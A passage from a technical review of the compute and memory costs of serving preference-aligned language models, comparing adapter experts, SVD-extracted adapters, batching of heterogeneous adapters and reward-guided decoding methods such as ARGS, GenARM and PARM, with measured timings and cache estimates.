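| Two adapter experts mixed by a router | 13.9 GB | 1 | 221 | 27 |
| Two adapter experts run separately | 13.9 GB | 2 | 110 | 13 |
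| Two full models | 27.0 GB | 2 | 85 | 10 |
| Three full models | 40.4 GB | 3 | 40 | 4 |

A second full model displaces 138 of the 223 short requests, 52 because of its weights and 86 because of its caches. Counting only the weights therefore leaves out most of the loss.

The two rows with adapter experts differ in how much cache they need, although Kong and colleagues give the same memory figure, 14 + 0.19m GB, for MOD, HoE and Evolutionary Soups. A router mixes the experts inside one pass through the model, which needs one cache, whereas MOD runs each expert separately and needs a cache for each. With two objectives, MOD therefore fits half as many requests into the same memory.

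A small second model can also need a large cache. GPT-2 large has about a ninth of LLaMA-2 7B's parameters, but with 36 layers and a width of 1,280 it needs 0.18 MB of cache per token, about a third of what LLaMA-2 7B needs. Using it to score the text at every token would reduce the number of short requests the GPU could hold from 223 to 160, although the model's weights take only 1.5 GB. A reward model that scores finished answers in a single pass needs no cache between tokens.

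Newer models have smaller caches because several query heads share one key-value head. *EpiKV* (2026) calculates that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 8 key-value heads needs 0.125 MiB per token. That is a quarter of what LLaMA-2 7B needs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) loaded Qwen3-14B on an 80 GB H100, and the serving program reported room for 245,088 tokens. LLaMA-2 7B has half as many parameters but room for only about 112,000 tokens, by the estimate above. Long texts still fill Qwen3-14B's cache quickly, since it holds 119 requests of 2,048 tokens but only seven of 32,768.

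A smaller cache per token raises the number of requests that fit, but it does not reduce the share that a second model displaces. If two equal models each have W GB of weights, the share of requests that still fits is

(72 − 2W) ÷ (2 × (72 − W))

The cache size cancels out. The share is 38% for LLaMA-2 7B and 36% for the newer Llama, which has slightly larger weights.

These counts are upper limits for requests that have reached their full length. Caches grow with every generated token, so a server can accept more requests than it has room to finish. When memory runs out, the server typically removes a request and discards its cache, which it must compute again later (*Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving*, 2026).

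### When requests share a prompt

Many requests start with the same text, such as a company's instructions to the model. A server can normally cache the keys and values for this text once and reuse them for all of those requests. Adapters prevent this because different experts, or different mixes of the same experts, compute different keys and values from the same text.

*ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) gives an example in which 16 adapters on Llama3-8B process the same 32,000-token text. Separate caches would take 4 GB per adapter, or 64 GB in total. ForkKV stores the base model's part of the cache once and adds a 64 MB low-rank part for each adapter, which reduces the total to about 5 GB. Sharing the base part is an approximation, because the adapters also change the inputs to later layers. On a tool-use test, this method lowered accuracy by 1.6%, while sharing the entire cache lowered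 it by 21%.

A steerable system serving 16 users with 16 different preference vectors could face the same problem. The solution may not transfer to Evolutionary Soups. Its adapters modify the feed-forward matrices, so the keys and values have no separate low-rank part to store. The keys and values differ between users only because the inputs to the later layers differ.

Methods that put the preference in the prompt can also prevent requests with different preferences from sharing cached values. MAESTRO places the preference at the start, so the cached values of every later token depend on it. A developer could put the shared instructions before the preference to keep their cache reusable, but would have to train the model with that order.

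### Turning full models into adapters

Most of these savings require experts in adapter form, but many public models come from full fine-tuning. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which HoE uses to convert them, splits the difference between the tuned and the base weights into components ordered by size:

Δ = W_tuned − W_base = UΣVᵀ

The diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure the size of each component. Keeping the r largest gives the adapter

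B = U_r Σ_r^½ and A = Σ_r^½ V_rᵀ

No other adapter of rank r has a smaller squared error. That error equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. It measures only how closely the adapter reproduces the weights, so a small error does not guarantee good answers.

Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025), in *PHLoRA*, tested the conversion on Amazon's Nova models. They measured how much of the difference each adapter preserved, as a share of the summed squares of all singular values. On TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial reports, the smallest model gave these results:

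| Version | Share preserved | Accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 32 | 44% | 83.5% | 48.1% |
| Rank 64 | 52% | 84.1% | 49.0% |
| Rank 512 | 77% | 85.0% | 51.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 85.0% | 51.7% |

An adapter that discards more than half of the difference by this measure loses only 1.5 points of accuracy. The tests used supervised fine-tuning on moderate amounts of data, and Vasani and colleagues leave models trained with DPO or PPO to future work.

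Compression does much more damage after heavy fine-tuning. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied SVD to five models trained on large datasets and measured how much of their improvement over the base model was lost. The average loss was 35.6% at one-eighth of the original size and 58.7% at one-sixteenth. For LLaMA-2 7B's feed-forward matrices, one-sixteenth would mean a rank of about 187, which is higher than the ranks that HoE and Evolutionary Soups use.

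The researchers attribute the error in extracted adapters to the amount of training data. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 14 million mathematics examples instead of 100,000, the average change to a weight was more than four times as large. At the same rank, an adapter extracted from larger changes has a larger error. Training an adapter from the start worked better than extracting one. On GSM8K, the fully tuned model scored 88.9%, a trained adapter 74.4% and an extracted one of similar size 69.8%. On the harder MATH benchmark, the trained adapter scored 49.8% and the extracted one 33.8%.

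The most direct evidence on alignment comes from Li and colleagues' tests of HoE. Their mathematics expert lost noticeable accuracy below rank 128, while rank 128 was enough for the assistant objectives. They also warn that SVD compression may fail in some settings.

An extracted adapter is unlikely to reproduce the weight changes from training exactly, even when it works well. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training with DPO, PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, but in the four models with reported ranks, the changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Discarding components therefore loses part of the change, though rank alone does not show whether that part is large enough to matter.

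DPO changed only 18.6% of the weights in the 8B Tulu 3 model, so a developer could save just those weights. Storing their new values, plus a map with one bit per model weight to mark which ones changed, would take about 4 GB, compared with 16 GB for the full model. This would reproduce the tuned model almost exactly, but the file would be six times the size of a rank-128 adapter for LLaMA-2 7B, and ordinary adapter software could not run it directly.

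D-QRELO instead stores the sign of every weight change and an average magnitude for each matrix, then applies SVD to the remaining error. At one-eighth of the original size, the average loss falls from 35.6% to 6.2%. On an 80 GB GPU, four uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B models took 63.1 GB and eight did not fit. With compression, sixteen took 62.9 GB. Each additional compressed model added about 3 GB, more than the 2 GB expected from the compression ratio alone.

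## The running cost of adapter experts

Unmerged adapters add little arithmetic to each token but can add a lot of time, because each GPU operation, however small, has a minimum duration.

### One layer, step by step

Each layer of LLaMA-2 7B has seven weight matrices, four for attention and three in the feed-forward block. The example below follows one token through the first feed-forward matrix, W, which turns 4,096 numbers into 11,008. The example uses two experts of rank 64 and a linear router.

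| Step | Result | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frozen matrix processes the input | Wx | 45.1 million | 90.2 million |
| The router scores the experts | λ₁ and λ₂ | 0.01 million | 0.02 million |
| Each adapter compresses the input to 64 numbers | A₁x and A₂x | 0.52 million | 1.05 million |
| Each adapter expands the result to 11,008 numbers | B₁A₁x and B₂A₂x | 1.41 million | 2.82 million |
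| The layer adds everything up | Wx + λ₁B₁A₁x + λ₂B₂A₂x | none | 0.04 million |

The two adapters need 3.9 million FLOPs, or 4.3% of what the frozen matrix needs.

HoE repeats these steps at all seven matrices. Each matrix has its own router layer, which takes the same input as the adapters, so the mix of experts can change from matrix to matrix and from token to token. The preference vector determines which experts take part. Li and colleagues assign every expert a preference vector of its own, and HoE selects the m experts whose vectors are closest to the user's. With two objectives, for example, there may be adapters for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A user who wants (0.8, 0.2) is closest to the first two, and HoE writes the preference as a weighted average of them:

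(0.8, 0.2) = 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.5, 0.5)

Routers also have preference vectors. If several routers have vectors close to the user's, HoE averages those routers' scores, using weights from the same kind of equation. This selection uses no trained parameters. It also limits the computation per token, because only m adapters are active even if the system holds more. Li and colleagues use four adapters for three objectives and six adapters for five objectives.

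Evolutionary Soups adapts only the feed-forward block and runs its router, called the gate, once per layer. The gate takes the token's hidden state (the vector that represents the token inside the model) after the attention step and scores each expert. The α-entmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Unlike the more common softmax, it can set a weight to exactly zero. The system selects a gate for the preference before it starts the answer, so the gate does not take the preference vector as an input, and the preference adds no work per token.

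Kong and colleagues' formula combines the experts' contributions at the end of the feed-forward block, after a nonlinear step, so a simple program might run the whole block once per expert. The block holds 64% of the model's parameters, so a second expert would add about 64% to the FLOPs. A better program avoids nearly all of this by computing the frozen products of the first two matrices once, since their input is the same for every expert. The third matrix is linear, so the program can take the weighted sum of the experts' intermediate results and then multiply by the frozen matrix once. Each expert then adds only the 1.4% for its own adapter products.

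The table gives the totals per token for LLaMA-2 7B, with rank-128 adapters for HoE. The last column is calculated for a program that computes every matrix product separately.

| System | Active adapters | Added FLOPs | Share of base model | Added matrix products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Soups, two objectives | 2 | 0.44 billion | 3.2% | 448 |
| Evolutionary Soups, three objectives | 3 | 0.62 billion | 4.6% | 640 |
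| HoE, three objectives | 3 | 1.94 billion | 14% | 1,568 |

HoE's 14% overhead is somewhat below the 23% inference overhead that Li and colleagues report. The base model's layers contain 224 multiplications by weight matrices. Both systems add more than that, but the added multiplications are much smaller.

### Why time grows faster than arithmetic

A GPU runs a model as a long series of operations, or kernels. The computer has to issue each operation and the GPU has to schedule it before its arithmetic can start. This launch overhead hardly matters for a large matrix product, but it matters a great deal for an adapter, because an H100 can read all of A₁ in the example above in 0.16 microseconds. If memory traffic were the only overhead, two Evolutionary Soups experts would add only 0.11 milliseconds to a decode step of at least 4.0 milliseconds.

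*AdaFuse* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared the added arithmetic with the added time on LLaMA-2 7B, using 50 queries run one at a time and generating 200 tokens for each. It tested three designs in which a router typically selects two adapters for each token from a larger set. These designs add skills such as mathematics and coding instead of preferences, but they compute the same kind of weighted sum.

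| Design | Matrices with adapters | Added parameters | Added FLOPs | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | none | none | 2.4 ms |
| PESC | feed-forward | 3.41% | 0.45% | 8.5 ms (+254%) |
| MoRAL | feed-forward | 3.41% | 0.91% | 8.6 ms (+258%) |
| MOLA | all linear layers | 4.89% | 0.61% | 25.3 ms (+954%) |

The paper lists 6.61 billion FLOPs per token for the base model, about half of what the 2P rule gives. LLaMA-2 7B also has 6.61 billion parameters without its embedding table, so the paper appears to count each multiply-add as one operation. The percentages are the same either way.

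The researchers attribute the delay to launch overhead. When they timed one MoRAL layer, the adapters took 0.05 milliseconds and the frozen part 0.03. The adapters were also slower at both low and high ranks, and when the layer processed 100 prompt tokens at once. This suggests that the number of operations matters more than their size. MOLA fits this explanation, since it adapts more matrices than the other two designs and slows the model down most, although it adds fewer FLOPs than MoRAL. But MOLA also doubles peak memory, from 12.9 to 26.3 GiB, with only 5% more parameters, so some of its slowness may come from inefficient software.

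The baseline of 2.4 milliseconds cannot be the time that a single user waits for each token in this set-up. With 16-bit weights, it would require reading 13.5 GB at 5.6 TB per second. *LoRA-Switch* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports the same timings and identifies the GPU as a single A100 with 80 GB. Reading the weights on that GPU takes at least 6.7 milliseconds per token. Storing the weights in fewer bits would not explain the difference, because the peak memory of 12.9 GiB is about what 16-bit weights need.

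The effect on the other rows depends on the source of the error. If every time in the table is too short by the same factor, the percentages are still correct. If only the baseline is wrong and the added 6.1, 6.2 and 22.9 milliseconds are correct, the increase falls to about 90% for PESC and MoRAL and 340% for MOLA, or less if the true baseline is above the minimum. With the baseline at that minimum, adapters that add less than 1% to the FLOPs would still nearly double the time per token. The two papers share their timings, so they count as one measurement.

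Each preference-expert design is most comparable to one that adapts the same matrices, which is MoRAL for Evolutionary Soups and MOLA for HoE. Launch overhead affects preference experts too, since the GPU handles their adapter products in the same way. The size of this overhead is uncertain because it depends on how the software groups the operations.

### Fewer operations per token

*AdaFuse* reduces the overhead by routing once per token. A single router at the first adapted matrix chooses two experts and their weights for the whole model. This choice determines every change to the matrices before the token goes through the remaining layers, so one operation can add the chosen adapters to the frozen matrices in all layers and subtract those of the previous token. The model then runs as if it had no adapters.

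AdaFuse's reported time is 3.1 milliseconds per token, 29% above the base model. The paper's headline speed-up is 2.4-fold, but its figures give 2.7-fold over PESC, the fastest of the other designs. In a separate test, merging the adapters one layer at a time reduced MoRAL's time from 8.5 to 4.5 milliseconds. AdaFuse took 4.2 milliseconds with the same layer-by-layer merging, so combining all the merges in one operation saved another 1.1 milliseconds.

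These times have the same problem as the baseline. If AdaFuse adapts all the feed-forward matrices, each merge has to move 17.3 GB, which takes an A100 at least 8.7 milliseconds, but the reported increase over the base model is only 0.7 milliseconds. For HoE, which adapts all linear layers, merging for every token would take at least 7.7 milliseconds per token on an H100, nearly twice as long as the base model's decode step. Merging for every token is therefore unlikely to help preference experts, even though it reduces the number of operations.

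Preference experts can reduce the number of operations without merging. Because the same few adapters are active for every token, a developer can stack their matrices:

λ₁B₁A₁x + … + λ_N B_N A_N x = [B₁ … B_N] Λ [A₁; …; A_N] x

The experts' A matrices form one tall matrix and their B matrices form one wide matrix, while Λ multiplies each expert's part of the compressed input by that expert's weight. Each adapted matrix then needs two added matrix products, regardless of the number of experts. HoE's router layers take the same input as the adapters, so they can be added to the tall matrix. This reduces HoE's added products from 1,568 to 448 and changes the answers only by rounding error.

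Serving software can also reduce the overhead of the operations that remain. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that vLLM records the sequence of GPU operations for a decode step and replays it for later steps, so the computer spends less time issuing each operation. This suits preference experts well because their operations can be the same at every step.

Routing only once per token may reduce answer quality, though the loss was small in *AdaFuse*. The system averaged 60.12% over five general benchmarks, compared with 60.22% for MoRAL and 60.45% for PESC, which route many times per token. Kong and colleagues tested a more extreme version for preferences, in which the gate reads the prompt and sets one mix of experts for all layers. On their helpfulness and safety task, this variant produced one of the two weakest sets of trade-offs with both LLaMA-2 7B and Qwen2-7B. Serving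 it to a single user would take little extra computation, because the system could merge the experts once and keep them merged for the whole answer. Routing once per token lies between this variant and the full system, and neither paper tests it on preferences.

### Different adapters in one batch

A company that serves many customers may have hundreds of adapters for one base model. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025), early serving systems ran a separate operation for each request's adapter, which lost most of the benefit of batching. Newer systems such as Punica and S-LoRA multiply the inputs of all requests by the base model's frozen weights in a single operation. A specialised operation then collects the inputs that belong to each adapter, applies that adapter's two matrices and adds the results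 to the base model's output for the same requests.

The time still depends on how many different adapters the batch contains. The *LoRazor* tests used an H100, vLLM and batches of 256 requests, and gave these times for a decode step:

| Distinct adapters | Requests per adapter | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 21.91 ms | 35.72 ms |
| 128 | 2 | 48.82 ms | 80.04 ms |

Every request used one adapter in both cases, so the useful arithmetic was about the same, but each step took 2.2 times as long with 128 adapters as with eight. Some of the increase is unavoidable, because the GPU has to read the extra 120 adapters. If they were the size of Kong and colleagues' experts, they would occupy 22 GB and take 6.7 milliseconds to read.

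vLLM also adds delay by starting more GPU blocks than the work requires. Each block processes a set number of rows, for example 16, and vLLM reserves enough blocks for the full batch for every adapter. In a batch of 256 rows, an adapter with two requests therefore gets 16 blocks when it needs only one, and the other 15 start and stop without processing any rows. With 128 such adapters, vLLM starts 2,048 blocks when 128 would be enough.

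LoRazor's first component, GridTrim, reserves only as many blocks as the adapter with the most requests needs. It also handles adapters with many requests separately, so that they do not enlarge the operation for all the others. The adapter computation stays the same. The other component, StepTrim, does change the answers. It switches a request's adapter off partway through the answer and lets the base model write the rest. With 128 adapters, the researchers measured these increases in requests per second over standard vLLM:

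| Change | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GridTrim | 2.33× | 2.44× |
| StepTrim | 1.14× | 1.42× |
| Both | 2.56× | 3.02× |

Most of the gain therefore comes from better-sized operations, without skipping any adapter work. GridTrim's throughput gain is about as large as the increase in the time of a single step when going from eight to 128 adapters, although the two measures are different. Part of the combined gain for Mistral-7B comes from answers that are 16% shorter. Measured in tokens per second, the combined gain is 2.53-fold. StepTrim also lowers accuracy by an average of 1.82 percentage points. With only four adapters in use, both changes together increase throughput by just 4% for Llama-3.2-3B and 12% for Mistral-7B.

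Adapters of different ranks can also slow each other down. Jaiswal and colleagues served adapters of rank 8 and rank 128 together on a 7B Llama model. The time within which 95% of rank-8 requests received their first token was 84% longer than on a server that handled only rank 8. The specialised operations size their work for the highest rank in the batch, so requests with small adapters wait for computation they do not need. To reduce this delay, the researchers place adapters of similar rank on the same servers.

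Separate servers can also make sense for popular adapters. At the company whose traffic Jaiswal and colleagues studied, the top five of more than a thousand adapters received over 70% of the requests. Merging such an adapter into its own copy of the base model removes the extra computation of applying the adapter, but traffic has to be heavy enough to keep that copy busy.

### Many preferences, few adapters

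In the LoRazor tests, more varied requests meant more adapters, whereas in HoE and Evolutionary Soups all preferences share the same few experts. With Evolutionary Soups and two objectives, 256 users with 256 different preferences still need only two adapters, so the slowdown from eight to 128 adapters should not occur.

It could return if one server handles several sets of experts. If 64 companies each had two experts of their own, the server would again hold 128 adapters, and each request would use two of them instead of one. GridTrim should help here, because it depends only on how the requests are spread over the adapters.

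Evolutionary Soups users with different preferences may also need different gates. If a batch uses all 40 gates, the GPU may have to read 84 MB of gate weights at each of the 32 layers, or 2.7 GB per step, which takes 0.8 milliseconds on an H100. The server also has to sort the requests by gate, so oversized operations could be a problem here too.

Launch overhead becomes less important as the batch grows, because each operation can process rows from all requests. As a rough estimate, suppose that the adapters add 6.2 milliseconds to every step, as reported for MoRAL. The table applies this to LLaMA-2 7B on an A100, with 500 tokens per request and the shortest possible step for the base model:

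| Requests in the batch | Base model's step | Increase from 6.2 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 ms | 90% |
| 100 | 19.8 ms | 31% |
| 200 | 33.0 ms | 19% |

A single user would wait almost twice as long for each token, while a busy server would lose much less of its throughput. With stacked adapters and recorded operations, the fixed overhead should shrink further, and the slowdown on a full server would approach the added arithmetic, which is 3.2% for two Evolutionary Soups experts or 14% for three HoE experts. These figures are estimates because neither *AdaFuse* nor *LoRazor* includes preference experts in its timings.

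Switching adapters off early is harder to transfer to preference alignment. LoRazor tested it on mathematics, database queries, and medical and science questions, whose answers a program can check. Even on these tasks, the effect varied widely. With Llama-3.2-3B, switching the adapter off after the first decode step lowered accuracy on medical questions by only 0.63 points. On science questions, using the adapter only for the prompt reduced accuracy from 90.0% to 52.6%. A preference such as harmlessness applies to the whole answer. If the safety expert stopped after the opening words, the base model would write the rest alone, and accuracy on these tasks does not indicate how safe the result would be.

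## The running cost of consulting another model at every token

With adapter experts, each token still takes one pass through one model. Reward-guided decoding adds passes through a second model, the guide. The added computation depends on the size of the guide, the number of guides and how much text each one processes per token.

### The rule for choosing the next token

Most of these methods choose the next token by the same rule. For a prompt x, an unfinished answer y and a candidate token v, the decoder computes

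score(v) = log π_base(v | x, y) + w × r(v)

where π_base is the base model's probability for the token, r(v) is the guide's reward for it and w sets the strength of the guidance. The decoder then takes the token with the highest score or samples in proportion to exp(score). Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the guide gives them rewards of 0 and 1. With w = 1, the second token's probability rises to 0.40, and with w = 2 it rises to 0.65.

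For several objectives, the last term becomes w₁r₁(v) + … + w_m r_m(v). A preference vector is the m weights in this sum, and the decoder can use different weights for every request.

The rule comes from RLHF, where the best policy gives each complete answer a probability proportional to π_base × exp(reward ÷ β), and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A decoder with w = 1/β is therefore meant to produce the same result as RLHF without changing any weights.

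An ordinary reward model learns to score complete answers, but the rule requires a reward for the next token of an unfinished one. The methods obtain this reward in different ways, and this step accounts for most of the difference in the computing resources they use.

### What one token costs

The example uses LLaMA-2 7B on an H100 with one user. The guide is either a second 7B model or TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. A pass through the base model takes 13.5 billion FLOPs and reads 13.5 GB of weights. A pass through TinyLlama takes 2.2 billion FLOPs and reads 2.2 GB.

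ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search) takes the k most likely next tokens, appends each one to the unfinished answer and has an ordinary reward model score the k texts. With cached keys and values, this takes

FLOPs per token = 2 × P_base + k × 2 × P_guide

With ten candidates and a 7B reward model, each token takes 148 billion FLOPs, 11 times as many as with the base model alone. The minimum time per token only doubles, from 4.0 to 8.0 milliseconds. The ten texts differ only in their last token, so the reward model can process them as one batch and load its weights once. Reading both models' weights, 27 GB in total, takes the full 8.0 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.15 milliseconds.

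ARGS takes twice as long as the base model only if the software scores the candidates together and caches the text it has already processed. Otherwise, it takes 11 to 13 times as long. If the software scores the candidates one after another, it reads the reward model's weights ten times, and each token takes at least 44 milliseconds. Without a cache, the reward model has to process the whole text again for every candidate. With a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer, the text averages 350 tokens, so scoring ten candidates takes 47 trillion FLOPs and at least 48 milliseconds per generated token.

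A busy server also loses the advantage of batching. Each request adds ten rows to the reward model's batch, so arithmetic becomes the limit on an H100 at about 30 simultaneous requests. Beyond that, GPU time for the reward model grows with its FLOPs.

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) avoids scoring candidates separately. Its guide is an autoregressive reward model, a language model whose log-probability for a token serves as the reward. One pass gives a reward for every token in the vocabulary (32,000 for LLaMA-2). With a 7B guide, generating a token takes 27 billion FLOPs, compared with 148 billion for ARGS, but both methods read 27 GB per token.

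Training on ordinary preference pairs raises the sum of the guide's token rewards for the preferred answer above the sum for the rejected one. Xu and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality in principle, because every reward function has an equivalent log-probability that leads to the same best policy. The proof covers probabilities of whole answers, but the decoder rescales probabilities at every token, so it only approximates that policy.

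Transfer-Q needs the most computation of these designs because it continues each candidate before scoring it. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, the base model extends ten candidates by 20 tokens each, and a reward model scores the results. Even with caching, choosing one token takes about 5.5 trillion FLOPs, 410 times as many as the base model uses alone. Batching the ten continuations reduces the weight reads to 20 for the base model and one for the reward model, which together take about 85 milliseconds.

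### One guide for each objective, or one for all

GenARM needs a separate guide for each objective, so with m objectives each token requires m + 1 model passes. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single guide that takes the preference vector as an input. Its adapters have the form B W A, where part of the small middle matrix W depends on the preference vector. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) also uses one guide, but the preference vector scales and shifts the outputs of its adapted layers. Both methods need two passes per token for any number of objectives.

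MOD applies the same rule in another form, adding up its m experts' log-probabilities with the user's weights instead of using a separate guide. Ideally, each expert's log-probability equals the base model's plus a reward for one objective, apart from a constant. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum therefore equals the base model's log-probability plus the weighted rewards, again apart from a constant. MOD needs m passes, one fewer than GenARM, but every expert must be as large as the base model. A variant, MOD-w2s (weak-to-strong), uses small experts to guide a large base model and needs m + 1 passes.

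The table shows the cost per token for two objectives, assuming that ARGS uses one reward model for both and that all models cache earlier tokens. The times include only reading the weights.

| Design | Added models | FLOPs | Weights read | Cache at 500 tokens | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | none | 13.5 billion | 13.5 GB | 0.26 GB | 4.0 ms |
| ARGS, ten candidates | one 7B | 148 billion | 27.0 GB | 0.52 GB | 8.0 ms |
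| ARGS, ten candidates | one 1.1B | 35.5 billion | 15.7 GB | 0.27 GB | 4.7 ms |
| GenARM | two 7B | 40.4 billion | 40.4 GB | 0.79 GB | 12.1 ms |
| GenARM | two 1.1B | 17.9 billion | 17.9 GB | 0.28 GB | 5.3 ms |
| PARM or UniARM | one 7B | 27.0 billion | 27.0 GB | 0.52 GB | 8.0 ms |
| PARM or UniARM | one 1.1B | 15.7 billion | 15.7 GB | 0.27 GB | 4.7 ms |
| MOD | two 7B experts, no base model | 27.0 billion | 27.0 GB | 0.52 GB | 8.0 ms |

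TinyLlama adds very little cache because it has only four key-value heads in each of its 22 layers. For ARGS, the table also assumes that all candidates share the cached text. A simpler program that copies the cache for each of the ten candidates needs 2.9 GB with the 7B reward model.

When the guide is an adapter on the base model, the server can store and read the shared weights once by running the two models as rows of one batch, the base model without the adapter and the guide with it. The FLOPs and the caches stay the same, but the server reads little more than 13.5 GB of weights instead of 27 GB. PARM's 7B guide for Alpaca-7B would allow this because it is an adapter on the same frozen model. A guide of a different size, such as TinyLlama, needs its own weights.

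A single guide can also serve users with different preferences in one batch. In PARM, all users share the matrices A and B, and only a 4-by-4 part of W differs between them. Xie and colleagues merge UniARM's scaling into the guide's weights to save time, so each merged copy works for only one preference. A server with many users could instead apply the scale and shift to each layer's outputs, which takes two operations per output number.

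### Two opposite rankings

In an early comparison published in 2024, Xu and colleagues timed these methods generating 128 tokens with a 7B base model and a 7B reward model on one RTX A6000. GenARM took 7.28 seconds, ARGS 7.74, CARDS 87.09 and Transfer-Q 130.53.

Li, Wang and colleagues introduced CARDS in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024). CARDS generates a short segment of text, scores it with an ordinary reward model, and either keeps it or generates another. Li, Wang and colleagues found CARDS about three times as fast as ARGS, but Xu and colleagues found it 11 times slower. Both teams used the same public base model, reward model and 128-token limit.

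| Test | Models | GPU | ARGS, per answer | CARDS, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | 7B and 7B | A6000 | 7.74 s | 87 s |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 7B and 7B | A6000 or L40S | 143 s | 45 s |

The likely explanation is how each program ran ARGS. Li and colleagues used 40 candidates and counted 5,120 reward-model calls per answer, one for each candidate at each of 128 tokens. The base model's 128 passes bring the total to 5,248 calls, which would take an A6000 at least 92 seconds if each call read 13.5 GB separately. Reprocessing the whole text for every candidate would also take more than a minute, even in batches and with a prompt of only 100 tokens. Either could account for most of the 143 seconds.

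Xu and colleagues' time of 7.74 seconds is too short for ARGS to have scored each candidate in a separate call. At the A6000's bandwidth of 768 GB per second, reading the weights of two 7B models once for each of 128 tokens already takes 4.5 seconds. The program must have scored the candidates together and reused the cached text, in which case ARGS needs 256 reads of a model's weights per answer. CARDS needs about 873 calls, which is more than ARGS needs with batched scoring but far fewer than it needs with separate calls, so each ranking of the two methods can be correct for the implementation it is based on.

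Newer tests show a similar spread. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, report 14.05 seconds per prompt for ARGS with 8B models, ten candidates and A100s. Reading both models' weights from memory for each of 128 tokens would take an A100 about two seconds in total. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, measured 127 seconds per answer for ARGS and 55 for CARDS, also with 8B models and with a limit of 150 tokens. Their numbers are close to those of Li and colleagues, but Ruqi Zhang co-wrote both papers, so the agreement is weak evidence that ARGS is inherently slow.

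Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the quality of each method's answers with those of a DPO-trained model. Counting ties as half a win, ARGS won 26.9% of the comparisons, Transfer-Q 33.7%, CARDS 41.9% and GenARM 51.4%. GenARM, the fastest method, therefore also gave the best answers in this test, while Transfer-Q scored lower despite its long continuations.

Changing how the decoder uses a reward takes almost no time compared with obtaining it. Wang and colleagues' method, reward shaping, finds a threshold for each decision, then pushes rewards above it towards a fixed maximum and rewards below it towards zero. This can help when the base model strongly favours an answer the user does not want. With ARGS, the method computes the threshold from the ten scores the decoder already has, so it needs no further model pass. It adds 0.27 milliseconds per token, or about 0.03 seconds to the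 14.05 seconds.

With that small addition, the average reward rose in all four tests, for example from 3.26 to 3.40. The same reward model guided and scored the answers, which favours the method. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers better than or equal to ordinary ARGS answers in 59% to 75% of comparisons, but these percentages count ties as successes.

### Measured savings from a single guide

PARM and UniARM both report timings for three objectives. In the first row of the table, TinyLlama guides LLaMA-2 7B Chat, and in the second, Tulu-2 7B guides Tulu-2 13B.

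| Base model and guides | GPU | Answer | MOD-w2s | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B with 1.1B | A40 | 512 tokens | 58.98 s | 48.39 s | 38.96 s | not tested |
| 13B with 7B | A800 | 128 tokens | not tested | 18.61 s | 8.69 s | 8.69 s |

Lin and colleagues describe PARM's inference as k times faster than GenARM's, where k is the number of objectives. That speedup applies only to the guide models, since the base model still has to run. With three objectives and small guides, PARM was 1.24 times as fast as GenARM overall.

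The first row also gives an estimate of the time one small guide adds. GenARM runs two more guides than PARM and takes 18.4 milliseconds longer per token, or 9.2 per guide. An A40 can read TinyLlama's weights in 3.2 milliseconds, so most of the 9.2 milliseconds probably goes to starting many small operations, as with adapters. If PARM's one guide also takes 9.2 milliseconds, the base model takes 67, so PARM's guide adds 14% and GenARM's three guides add 41%.

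MOD-w2s took 22% longer than GenARM, although both ran one 7B model and three 1.1B models. The number of passes cannot explain this difference, so it probably comes from the software. A similar gap between two other methods in a table like this could also come from the software.

The saving is greater with larger guides. In the second row, GenARM reads 1.7 times as many bytes as PARM but takes 2.1 times as long. UniARM and PARM take the same time because both run one guide of the same size.

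A single guide also gave better trade-offs. In the first test, PARM's hypervolume was 82.1, compared with 44.4 for GenARM. In the second, it was 119.2 for PARM, 97.4 for GenARM and 125.6 for UniARM. Lin and colleagues argue that separately trained guides can conflict when a decoder adds up their rewards. They were testing their own method, but Xie and colleagues, who developed a competitor, also found PARM ahead of GenARM.

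### Smaller guides

A guide that runs once per token increases FLOPs by a fraction equal to its parameter count divided by the base model's. TinyLlama adds 16% to a 7B model, and a 7B guide adds about 10% to a 70B model. The same guide adds a smaller percentage as the base model grows.

Xu and colleagues tested this with one 7B guide and Tulu-2 base models of three sizes. At 7B, the guided model did better than a DPO-trained model of the same size, and at 13B it came close. At 70B, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO without requiring DPO training of the 70B model.

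PARM's tests do not show how much quality is lost by going from a 7B guide to a 1.1B guide, because Lin and colleagues used the two sizes on different tasks. The evidence for ordinary reward models is less encouraging. Li and colleagues replaced a 7B reward model with one of 3 billion parameters and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10:

| Method | With 7B reward model | With 3B reward model |
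|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 5.82 | 3.49 |
| CARDS | 6.28 | 5.48 |

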